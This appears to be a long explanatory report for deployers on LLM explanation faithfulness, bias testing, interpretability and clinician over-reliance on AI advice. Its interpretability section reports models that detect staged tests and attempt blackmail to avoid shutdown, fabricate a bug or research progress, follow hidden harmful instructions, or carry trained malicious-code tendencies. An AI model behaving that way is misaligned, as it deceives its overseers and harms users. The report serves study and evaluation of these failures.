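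*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automated the search for such omissions in hiring, loan and university admission decisions. An LLM reads a sample of cases, proposes facts that might affect the decision, and writes paired versions of each case with and without them. In the loan task, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when an added sentence identified them as members of a minority religion. Its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4 percent of the decisions that flipped. The search also found influences that earlier researchers had not tested by hand, such as Spanish fluency and the formality of the writing.

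Some researchers think that hint tests make stated reasoning look worse than it is. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that any short explanation must leave things out, so one that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than false. When the hint was a professor's opinion, sampling 16 explanations per question instead of one raised the chance that at least one mentioned it to almost 90 percent for one small model. The chance stayed below 50 percent for the other two models, and extra samples hardly helped when the hint was a hidden label or a visual mark. This argument is a good reason not to dismiss the rest of an explanation that omits a hint, but it is less help to a recruiter who reads one explanation and needs to know whether the applicant's race affected the result.

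### How much of the reasoning users see

Some products show users the full chain of thought, while others show only a summary or the final answer. Open-weight models can show all of it. When OpenAI released its first reasoning models in 2024, it gave users a summary instead of the raw text. Xu and colleagues could not obtain the reasoning text of the three commercial models they tested. A deployer should ask the vendor which version its staff will see, because the difference can be large. In Young's study, a keyword search found the hint in about 87.5 percent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93 percent of its chains of thought and in none of its answers.

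Developers also read chains of thought to watch for unwanted behaviour, and how well this works is called monitorability. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

### The changed-fact test

A deployer can run a small version of these experiments on its own cases without access to the model's internals. It makes two copies of each case, changes one fact in one copy that should not affect the decision, and runs both with the instructions and documents staff normally use. It then counts how often the answer changes and how often the explanation cites the fact.

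In another example with invented numbers, an employer uses an LLM to recommend which applicants to interview, and its written criteria give no credit for knowing someone at the company. The employer makes two copies of each of 200 past applications, one with the line "Applied through the company website" and the other with "Referred by a current employee". The recommendation changes for 60 of the 200 applicants, and 15 of those 60 explanations cite the referral. The disclosure rate is 15 divided by 60, or 25 percent.

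The 25 percent figure is not yet reliable, because many LLMs choose their words partly at random and can give different answers to the same prompt. The employer should first run the website copies twice with nothing changed. If 20 of the 200 recommendations differ between the identical runs, then about 20 of the 60 changes would probably have happened without the referral, leaving about 40 that the referral caused. An explanation does not need to cite a fact that had no effect, so the disclosure rate could be as high as 15 out of 40, or 37.5 percent. If 58 recommendations had differed between the identical runs, the employer would have almost no evidence that the referral mattered, and the 25 percent would mean very little.

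The direction of the changes is a further check, because random changes should go both ways about equally. If 50 of the 60 applicants gained an interview recommendation when the line read "referred" and 10 lost one, chance alone would produce a split that uneven less than once in a million tests. Arcuschin and colleagues use this comparison, known as McNemar's test. It can miss a fact that helps some applicants and hurts just as many others, so the employer should also look at the total number of changes.

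To find out which applicants the referral affected, the employer has to repeat the runs. If the LLM recommends an applicant in two of ten runs without the referral and nine of ten with it, the effect is much clearer than if a single answer changed. Ten runs of each copy for 200 applicants come to 4,000 runs, so an employer might repeat the runs only for the 60 applicants whose recommendation changed.

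The employer must also decide in advance what counts as citing the fact. An explanation that begins "this referred applicant has six years' experience" mentions the referral but does not give it as a reason. In Young's results, a method that started with a keyword search found that models disclosed the professor's opinion 97.3 percent of the time, while a stricter judge, which checked whether the reasoning depended on that opinion, found 53.9 percent. The employer should apply the same rule to the 140 applicants whose recommendation did not change. If a quarter of those explanations also cite the referral, the recruiter cannot use a citation to tell whether the referral changed the decision.

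Testers need to choose the planted fact carefully in medicine, because age and sex are often relevant to the diagnosis. A clinician should confirm that the fact is irrelevant to the diagnosis of each patient in the test. The patient's insurer is a safer choice for most diagnoses.

If the fact changes many answers, the deployer should try to remove it from the input or stop using the system for that decision. A high disclosure rate helps reviewers catch the problem, but applicants without a referral are still at a disadvantage.

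### Why passing does not prove faithfulness

Passing the test shows only that one fact, in one wording, had no large hidden effect on the cases tested. The employer that checked referrals still doesn't know whether postcodes have a hidden effect. With 60 changed answers, even the simple 25 percent estimate has an uncertainty range of about 16 to 37 percent, and the test would probably miss an effect on a few applicants in every thousand.

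The result may also change when the instructions change. Karvonen and Marks found that telling models to ignore race and gender almost eliminated the bias in simple tests. The bias returned when they added realistic details such as the company's name, its description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. A deployer therefore needs to test the system exactly as its staff use it, and repeat the test when the vendor updates the model or someone edits the prompt.

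The changed-fact test detects reasons that an explanation leaves out, so an explanation can pass even if its stated reasons had no effect on the answer. To check the stated reasons, the deployer can remove a fact that the explanation cites and see whether the answer changes. Afolabi and colleagues blanked out the words in each question that a step of the reasoning quoted, and only about 10 percent of the removals changed the answer. However, the answer may stay the same even when the model used the removed fact. If a patient's fever and lactate both point to sepsis, for example, the model may use both and still give the same answer when either one is removed.

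*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) cites Parcalabescu and Frank's argument that such tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, not how it works inside. More testing of this kind cannot remove that limit. A model could cite the referral every time it mattered and still misstate how much weight the referral had. Checking that would require studying the model's internal computations, which few deployers can do.

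Staff can still check whether a stated reason is true. If an LLM writes that an applicant has no nursing licence, the recruiter can check the résumé. If the résumé lists a licence, the LLM made a mistake, whether or not that was the real reason for its recommendation. If the licence is missing and the job requires one, the recruiter has a sound reason to reject the applicant that does not depend on the LLM.

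## What developers can see inside a model, and what reaches its users

Changing an input can show that a fact affected a model's answer, but not how the model used it. To find out how, interpretability researchers study the model's internal computations. They usually need its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, which the developers of many leading models keep secret. A hospital or law firm using one of these models therefore depends on what the developer finds and chooses to publish.

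### Changing one concept inside a model

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model completed it with "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, so the team looked for it inside the model.

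An LLM processes text in layers. At each word or part of a word, every layer updates an activation, which is a long list of numbers, and the last layer's activation determines what comes next. To translate a middle layer's activation into words, the team measured how small changes to it affected the last layer, both at the same point in the text and at later points. Averaging these effects over 1,000 text samples gave a table of numbers, J, for each layer. For an activation h, the calculation is

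word scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h)).

Here, norm rescales the numbers, W is the table the model uses to convert its last activation into word scores, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. The team calls this method the Jacobian lens.

"Spider" appeared in the lists for the middle layers, but it might have had no influence on the answer. To test this, the team edited the activation, in which each word has its own direction. They swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" and left the rest unchanged, so an activation with 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant" (invented numbers) would end up with 1 and 5. The model then answered 6, the number of legs on an ant, as it should if it had been using "spider" to work out the answer.

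The team repeated the test on 50 questions that each depended on an unstated fact. The swap produced the predicted answer in 70 percent of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54 percent on the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the unstated fact took effect about 17 percent earlier in the layers than swapping the answers did. This suggests that the model used the animal first and then derived the number, and that the swap did not simply replace some of the answer "8" already contained in the "spider" direction. One likely reason for the failures is that the lens only has directions for single words or parts of words, and many concepts need several words.

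### What probes, sparse autoencoders and circuits can establish

An older method that needs less computing is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to detect one concept in a model's activations. To look for information about asthma in a medical model, they would record its activations as it processes charts of patients with and without asthma, then train the probe to tell the two groups apart. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it.

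Gurnee and colleagues show how large that gap can be. When they gave their model a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often whatever the task. They then replaced "Spanish" with "French" inside the model. When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When they asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, so only the answer about the author depended on the concept shown in the lens.

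A probe also finds only what someone thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder avoids this by learning, without labels, to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary of features. Researchers must then work out what each feature means, often from the texts that activate it most. In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. If a vendor searches such a dictionary and finds no feature for race, the model may still represent race in a way the dictionary missed.

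Researchers can also turn a feature up or down. When Anthropic turned up a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model began mentioning the bridge in unrelated conversations. This result is good evidence that the feature affects the output, but adjusting features may not be the best way to control a model. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark in which ordinary prompting and further training often steered LLMs better than interpretability methods did.

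Circuit tracing follows the connections between features for one prompt. When a Claude model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activated features for Dallas, then Texas, then Austin. A trace can show which features contributed to one answer, but the model may compute the next answer differently. In 2025 Amodei said that researchers had found only a small number of circuits, by hand, and that there were probably millions.

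None of these methods gives a full account of a decision. The Jacobian lens can put only part of an activation into words, and that part never made up more than 10 percent of the activation's total variation. It strongly influenced what the model could report and the model's multi-step reasoning, but routine processing often bypassed it. Gurnee and colleagues warn that sufficiently practised misconduct might bypass it too.

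### How much researchers can read so far

Researchers disagree about how much of a model can be interpreted. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, argued in an essay that neural networks are much less tangled than most of the field believes. One neuron in an early image model responded to both cat faces and car fronts, and researchers had taken it as proof that networks mix unrelated concepts. Cammarata thinks it detects a pointed shape that both share. In 2023 he managed to interpret 1.7 percent of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. He now estimates that about 70 percent of the neurons in a random sample of 500 have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

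A sample of 500 gives a margin of error of only about four percentage points, so chance doesn't explain the increase, but the definition of a single meaning might. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, said that the essay defines the term too loosely and that the work was "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", as IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports. He also pointed out that neurons can have combined effects that nobody would guess from reading each one separately. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of a top model's workings, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Hilton and Cammarata are measuring different things, since a person can know what most of a model's neurons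 mean individually without understanding what they do together.

### When internal evidence changes the reading of a test

A developer can learn something useful without understanding the whole model. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 access to a company's email in a staged scenario. The emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that day. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, so a reviewer who saw only that result would probably have recorded a pass.

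There was reason for doubt, because "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens early in the prompt. The team removed the directions for these and similar words and ran the scenario another 180 times. The share of runs in which the model's reasoning stated that the situation was a test fell from 71 percent to 3 percent, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180 runs. Its good behaviour had therefore depended partly on internal signals that the scenario was artificial. Customers do not use the edited model, so 13 in 180 does not estimate how often Sonnet 4.5 would attempt blackmail in a real office. The edited model refused in the other 167 runs, and its stated reason was often that blackmail is wrong.

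The team also applied the lens to cases from Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. In one, the model failed to find a bug in some code, inserted a fake one and prepared to present it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared in the lens when the model changed course, and "fake" appeared before the model had written anything about deception. The transcript already recorded the misconduct, so the lens mainly added detail about when it began. The blackmail result is stronger because it changes what someone should conclude when a model passes a test. But neither case shows that Anthropic delayed or withdrew a model because of what its researchers saw inside it.

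### Evidence about models that have been replaced

Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5, the main model studied in *A global workspace in language models* (2026), on 29 September 2025. It announced the study on 6 July 2026, so a hospital that chose Sonnet 4.5 at its launch would have waited 40 weeks for the blackmail finding. By then Anthropic had released Sonnet 4.6, four newer versions of Opus and the more capable Claude Fable 5.

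This pace is normal for the industry. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 benchmarks into an index of model capability. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days from March 2023. The 17 models that led it after that, up to June 2026, did so for a median of about seven weeks each. Epoch counts any higher score as a change of leader, even if the difference is within the margin of error, so there were somewhat fewer meaningful changes.

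Clinical trials take even longer than laboratory studies. Suppose, for illustration, that a hospital needs six months to design a trial, a year to enrol patients and six months to analyse the results. At the median pace, about 15 models would take the lead in those two years.

A model can stay in use after it loses the top place on an index, however. A product may run on the same model for a year or more, and its users then need studies of that model. The Jacobian lens is also quicker to repeat than a trial, because a developer can calculate the tables for a new model from a fixed set of text samples. Findings about one model may not apply to the next, so a deployer should check which version a study tested before relying on it.

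Outside researchers face a further delay because they can usually study only open-weight models. Since January 2026, the best of these have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example of the lens on an open model, which is a useful check on the method but not on Anthropic's findings about Claude.

Amodei foresaw this race in 2025. He said that Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and that he would bet strongly on a true "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. He also described an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several other teams found it, some of them using interpretability tools. As of October 2026, the 2027 goal still looks distant. The lens has found signs of misconduct in selected cases, but a developer cannot claim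 that a method detects most problems without knowing how many it misses. The researchers also cannot make sense of some of the lens's word lists. It is too early to judge the longer forecast, which runs to between 2030 and 2035.

### What reaches a hospital or law firm

A developer's main publication about a new model is usually a system card, which describes the model's tests, abilities and known risks. It can be valuable, but its evidence comes from the developer's own test conditions, which may differ from a deployer's. The system card for Opus 4.5, for example, describes a test that gave the model fabricated search results saying that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model left these results out of its answer and reported invented research progress instead. When Gurnee and colleagues later applied the lens, the words at that point included "fake", "injection" and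 "fraud", which suggests that the model had classified the results as an attack. This helps explain the omission, which could otherwise look like an attempt to protect the company, but it doesn't explain the invented progress.

A law firm usually buys a drafting tool from a vendor rather than the model itself. The vendor has added its own instructions, a database of cases and perhaps a filter, none of which the model's system card covers. The instructions alone can matter a great deal. Gurnee and colleagues tested Haiku 4.5 on 100 short scenarios in which the instructions gave it a professional role and a hidden aim. One told a legal assistant to exaggerate legal risks so that clients would pay larger retainers, and another told a medical consultant to promote traditional remedies over evidence-based medicine. On a scale from 0 (refusing and telling the user) to 1 (openly promoting the hidden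 aim), the model averaged 0.38. Neither a client reading the model's advice nor a law firm that had read only the system card would see those instructions.

A vendor's own summary of the testing is useful if it names the exact model version, gives the date of the last change and reports tests of the finished product on the kind of work the firm does. A statement that the underlying model passed its developer's safety tests does not show how often the product invents a citation. If the vendor will not say which model the product uses, the firm cannot match the product to any system card and can rely only on its own tests.

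Interpretability findings also do not address what most deployers want to know. Nigam Shah, a Stanford professor of medicine, distinguishes explanations that help engineers debug a model, explanations that identify what drove a prediction, and explanations that give users grounds for trust, as Wladawsky-Berger recounts on his technology blog. Most of the results above are of the first kind. Orgad and colleagues note that a radiologist needs to know whether a diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features, and that a finding such as "layers 7 and 9 interact together" is too vague even for a developer fixing a fault.

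A few organizations that use AI have the staff to look inside models themselves. In *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability* (Cesa and Cardona Castellanos, 2026), two quantitative analysts at Barclays discuss their method for monitoring AI with interpretability tools. Most hospitals have no comparable team. Law firms may know the research mainly as news. For example, the firm Paul, Weiss explained the Anthropic study to its podcast audience in *Finding a Precondition for Consciousness?*. A lawyer would learn about Claude from the episode, but nothing about the drafting tool she uses.

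### Which risks need a look inside

Deployers can measure many of the failures they worry about without knowing how a model works. A hospital can compare sepsis alerts with its patients' outcomes, an employer can compare selection rates for men and women, and a lawyer can look up every citation. A complete account of the model's internal workings would not replace these checks, because a model can work exactly as its developer intended and still be unsuitable for a particular hospital's patients.

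Internal tools are more useful when a model behaves differently under test, as in the blackmail scenario, or when it misbehaves only in response to a trigger that no tester thinks to try. Gurnee and colleagues also examined a model with a trained tendency to write malicious code, and the words "secretly" and "trick" appeared in the lens. A software team might run thousands of ordinary tests without meeting the one condition that makes a model write such code.

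Looking inside a model can also help a developer find the cause of a fault and check the repair. In one experiment, the same team trained Haiku 4.5 to write honest reflections on its work when interrupted. Its average dishonesty score on long coding tasks without interruptions fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing 176 internal directions for words related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22. The training had therefore worked largely through those concepts, which testing the model's outputs alone could not have shown.

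### Whether to wait for better tools

Those who would delay deployment can point out that more testing does not solve the problem of a model that detects tests. If Sonnet 4.5 behaved well partly because a scenario looked staged, it could pass a thousand more staged scenarios for the same reason, and a more capable model might detect subtler ones. Orgad and colleagues argue that nobody can fully establish what a model is optimising for without interpretability. The stakes have also risen after a summer in which, according to *Media Monitor*, swarms of AI agents broke out of their containment and disrupted parts of the public internet, often without their developers' knowledge. Amodei calls it "basically unacceptable" for people to be totally ignorant of how very powerful, autonomous systems work.

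Amodei favors making companies disclose how they test their models, including how they use interpretability. He does not think governments should require internal inspections yet, because the practice is so new that nobody knows what a law should require.

One argument for relying on behavioural evidence is that patients benefit or suffer from what a system does, and a good trial measures that directly, as trials did for drugs whose mechanism nobody understood. Waiting up to ten years for an "MRI" would deny patients any benefit in the meantime. Researchers might still lack certainty after the wait, since Nanda doubts that they can guarantee a complete picture of a network. Interpretability also relies on behavioural evidence. Gurnee and colleagues knew that "spider" mattered because changing it changed the answer.

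Whether behavioural evidence is enough depends on how closely a test can match real use. A hospital can test a chart summariser on last month's records, with the same format and instructions as in daily work, so the model has few ways to tell the test from real use. That evidence is enough if the hospital also checks for omissions and repeats the test after updates. An agent with access to a company's email and payments is harder to test realistically, because nobody can safely give it chances to do serious harm with real money and real secrets. The argument for waiting is much stronger for that kind of work, and a company can act on it by withholding the access while still using the same model to summarise documents.

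## Measuring and reducing over-reliance on AI advice

A hospital can test a chart summariser thoroughly and still not know how accurate its doctors will be when they use it, because their accuracy also depends on which outputs they accept. Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. A deployer can measure each by counting how often it happens.

### What a reviewer adds to the system's accuracy

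The accuracy of the final decision depends on three rates:

final accuracy = (AI's accuracy × person's accuracy when the AI is right) + (AI's error rate × person's accuracy when the AI is wrong).

In a hypothetical example, reviewers reach the right answer in 97 percent of cases where the AI is right and 40 percent of cases where it is wrong. If the AI is right 90 percent of the time, final accuracy is 0.9 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.40, or 91.3 percent. If the AI is right only 70 percent of the time, final accuracy falls to 79.9 percent. A person who scores 80 percent alone would gain nothing from using the 70 percent accurate AI.

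The same numbers show what the review itself contributes. Reviewers add the AI errors they correct and subtract the right answers they overturn.

| AI alone | Errors corrected | Right answers overturned | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 12.0 points | 2.1 points | 79.9% |
| 80% | 8.0 points | 2.4 points | 85.6% |
| 90% | 4.0 points | 2.7 points | 91.3% |
| 96% | 1.6 points | 2.9 points | 94.7% |

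Once the AI is right more than about 93 percent of the time, these reviewers make the result less accurate. That is a reason to find out why they overturn right answers, but not enough reason to remove them, since the errors they correct may be much more serious than the ones they introduce.

To measure over-reliance, a deployer needs a fourth figure, the reviewers' unaided accuracy on the cases the AI gets wrong. AI systems often fail on hard cases, which people might also get wrong without advice. If the reviewers would have scored 45 percent on those cases unaided, their score of 40 percent means the advice lowered their accuracy by 5 points, but if they would have scored 80 percent, the drop is 40 points. The deployer should also repeat the measurements when the system changes, because people who rarely see an error may stop looking for one.

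*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent. Weighting these results for suggestions that are right 70 percent of the time gives a final accuracy of about 62 percent for the least experienced group and 71 percent for the very experienced group, compared with 70 percent for someone who accepted every suggestion.

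### Trained physicians and planted errors

The radiologists saw a suggestion with every image, whereas many doctors can choose whether to consult an LLM. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested physicians who had that choice. The 44 participants, recruited in Pakistan between June and August 2025, had all completed 20 hours of training in what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

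Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half the physicians received error-free recommendations from GPT-4o, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases. All could use ordinary medical references and were free to ignore the AI. About 70 percent consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician. Three physicians graded the answers without knowing who had received which advice. They gave credit for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

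The group with error-free advice scored 84.9 percent on average, and the group with flawed advice scored 73.3 percent. The raw gap is 11.6 points, but the main result is an adjusted difference of 14.0 points (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Adjustment estimates what the gap would have been if the two groups had been alike in other respects. With only 22 people in each, random assignment can easily leave one group with more experienced doctors or more answers to the easier cases. The adjustment implies that if both groups had received the same advice, the one that got flawed advice would have scored about 2.4 points higher, so the raw gap understated the harm. The difference in how often physicians put the correct diagnosis first also grew after adjustment, from 14.4 to 18.3 points.

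Both figures are averages over six cases, only three of which contained errors. If the advice made no difference on the other three, the loss on the flawed cases was about 28 points. It was probably larger for the physicians who read the advice, since the average includes those who did not. GPT-4o is an old model, but this matters less than usual because the experimenters wrote the errors themselves. The trial's small size is a bigger concern. Its protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists 50 people enrolled, six more than the results cover, and in groups this small a few missing people could change the estimate.

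The trial had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice left physicians worse off than no advice. If unaided physicians would have scored 80 percent on these cases, error-free advice would have added about 5 points and flawed advice would have taken away about 7. If they would have scored 70 percent, even advice with errors in half the cases would have helped on average. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) did include a group without AI, but it tested different physicians, so that group's score cannot serve as the missing baseline.

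Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the trial shows the ordinary effect of false information. Doctors also make more errors when they read a wrong laboratory result or a colleague's mistaken note, and nobody would call that automation bias. To show that the AI mattered, the trial would have needed a third group that received the same errors under a colleague's name. The objection is sound as a point about causes, but a hospital still needs to know how many wrong recommendations its doctors follow, whatever the reason. The cause does affect the choice of remedy, because if people tend to believe any plausible advice, teaching them to be suspicious of AI will not be enough, and they will need a quick way to check it.

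Over-reliance also predates LLMs and occurs outside experiments. *Black Box Warning* cites research in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases. In 10 percent, this led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

### Physicians who saw the system fail

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether people stop trusting a system after seeing it fail repeatedly, using 223 physicians in two experiments. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients, one at a time. An AI had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. Both kinds of patient responded identically, so the AI's labels were useless.

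In the first experiment, 70 percent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 percent without it. The 105 physicians treated 89 percent of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56 percent of the others. They then rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups, but the physicians gave it 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others.

In the second, the drug had no effect, and 70 percent of patients recovered with or without it. The 118 physicians still gave the drug to 78 percent of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37 percent of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 47.2 for the others, though the correct rating for both was 0.

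Part of the explanation may be that following the label limited what the physicians could learn. In the second experiment, the average physician treated 23 or 24 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and saw about 16 of them recover. Most of the six or seven untreated patients also recovered, but a physician who didn't make that comparison could conclude that the drug worked. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the average physician also left about 19 of the other 30 patients untreated, enough to show that people recovered without the drug, and still rated it as moderately effective.

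The task was artificial. The disease was invented, and the physicians knew only each patient's label and were not told whether the AI had been validated. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following the labels may have been a sensible response to so little information. That explanation fits the early treatment decisions better than the ratings, which the physicians gave after seeing all 60 outcomes. An earlier study by the same team found the same pattern among internet users, although it did not explicitly attribute the labels to an AI. This supports the objection by Zwaan and colleagues that false information misleads people whatever its source. People have also followed biased AI recommendations in hiring.

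A hospital therefore cannot assume that doctors will notice from experience that a classification is bad. Someone has to count recoveries with and without treatment under each label. The physicians in the experiment had to do this in their heads.

### People and AI compared with either alone

Experiments with planted errors show that people can be misled, but not whether they do better with AI overall. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measured differences in Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, which means the average person with AI would outscore about 74 percent of those without it. But people with AI did worse, by 0.23, than the better of the person or the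 AI working alone.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. One research team used the same set-up for two of its tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55 percent, the AI 73 percent and the two together 69 percent. When identifying birds, people alone scored 81 percent, the AI 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI.

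Relying too little on AI advice can also lead to worse decisions. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians had a median score of 76 percent with an LLM and 74 percent without, which was not a statistically significant difference. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the LLM alone scored 16 points above the physicians who worked without it. The physicians with the LLM therefore had better advice available but mostly failed to benefit from it. Radiologists in a study by Agarwal and colleagues also gave an AI's predictions too little weight, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026). A hospital that urges more scepticism every time someone wrongly accepts AI advice may replace over-reliance with under-reliance.

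The pattern has persisted with generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) combined 420 newer papers, almost none of which were in the first analysis. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53, but did worse than the better of the two by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects, because few experiments tested the AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the data, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some entries may be wrong. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, which supports dividing the work as well as reviewing it. This is a correlation across experiments, though, and the tasks people choose to divide may differ from the rest.

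### Judging before seeing the advice

One simple remedy is to have people record their own answer before they see the AI's. Studies of this remedy appear to disagree.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), tested 70 US physicians on up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. One group read the AI's analysis before answering. The other answered first, then saw the AI's analysis and a comparison of the two, and could revise. Physicians scored 85 percent when they saw the analysis first, 82 percent when they saw it after answering, and 75 percent on the answers they gave before seeing it. The 3-point difference could easily be due to chance, since the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the group that saw the analysis first did 8.9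 percent better.

Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a *Nature Medicine* study in which nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, used an AI tool to assess skin conditions. Those who saw the AI's suggestion first, including the physicians, deferred to it more, and they deferred especially strongly when an LLM's explanation was shown first.

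These findings are compatible, because deferring helps when the advice is right. In Everett's trial, the AI alone averaged 87 percent, well above the unaided physicians, and nobody planted errors in its advice. In an invented example, people who see the advice first are right in 99 percent of cases when the AI is right and 30 percent when it is wrong, while people who judge first are right in 95 and 50 percent. If the AI is right 90 percent of the time, people who see the advice first are right in 92.1 percent of all cases, and people who judge first in 90.5 percent. If the AI is right 70 percent of the time, the figures are 78.3 and 81.5 percent. With these rates, judging first is better whenever the AI is right less than about 83 percent of the time.

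A hospital might therefore ask physicians for an independent judgement before they see the AI's answer when it hasn't yet validated the system, when the system performs poorly on a certain group of patients, or when following a wrong answer would be much worse than rejecting a right one. In Everett's trial, judging first added only 57 seconds per case, or 92 seconds after excluding physicians who had not followed the instructions. Scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after physicians saw the AI's analysis and fell in 12. A hospital that keeps physicians' answers from before and after can count such changes in its own work. Judging first may also help doctors keep skills that they could lose through long reliance on AI.

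The AI's analysis should also be independent of the physician's. The physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the AI system along with the case. The AI was instructed to analyse the case independently, but its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48 percent of a sample of cases, compared with 3 percent when the AI went first. Agreement of this kind can reassure a physician without adding any evidence. The AI should produce and save its analysis before it receives the physician's answer.

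### How explanations affect reviewers

Even an unfaithful explanation can help a reviewer if it points to something the reviewer can check. But explanations can also make wrong answers more persuasive. In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians advice from deliberately biased models, and adding image-based explanations did not significantly reduce the harm. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of explanations in their 2024 analysis, but in the 2026 analysis, people gained more from AI when it provided explanations.

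The format of AI advice affects how accurate its users are. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases. A control group worked alone, and the others saw GPT-4's diagnosis in one of three forms: with little or no explanation, at the top of a list of five possible diagnoses, or with step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy was 12.2 points higher with step-by-step reasoning than in the control group. The diagnosis with little or no explanation added 5.0 points and the list added 2.5, but either gain could be due to chance.

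Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors, but their results support this only in comparison with the list. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the advice in 80.0 percent of cases with the list and 30.4 percent with the reasoning, which was no better than the 30.6 percent with the bare diagnosis. Some of the reasoning's advantage came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80 percent of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75 percent when it gave a bare answer. Among cases where the model was right in every format or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect, although there were fewer of these cases to compare. The results more clearly support caution with lists, which may make doctors less likely to consider a diagnosis that is missing from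 them.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reported a smaller benefit. The average accuracy of 76 dermatologists rose from 79.9 percent with AI advice alone to 82.7 percent when the advice came with explanations. Thirty-four improved, 20 got worse and 22 did not change.

Expertise also affects how much people rely on AI advice. In the Columbia study, an LLM's explanations improved the accuracy of members of the public by about 13 percent when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21 percent when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when bad advice came with a convincing explanation, and medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. Deployers therefore should not test explanations only on senior specialists if trainees or patients will use them.

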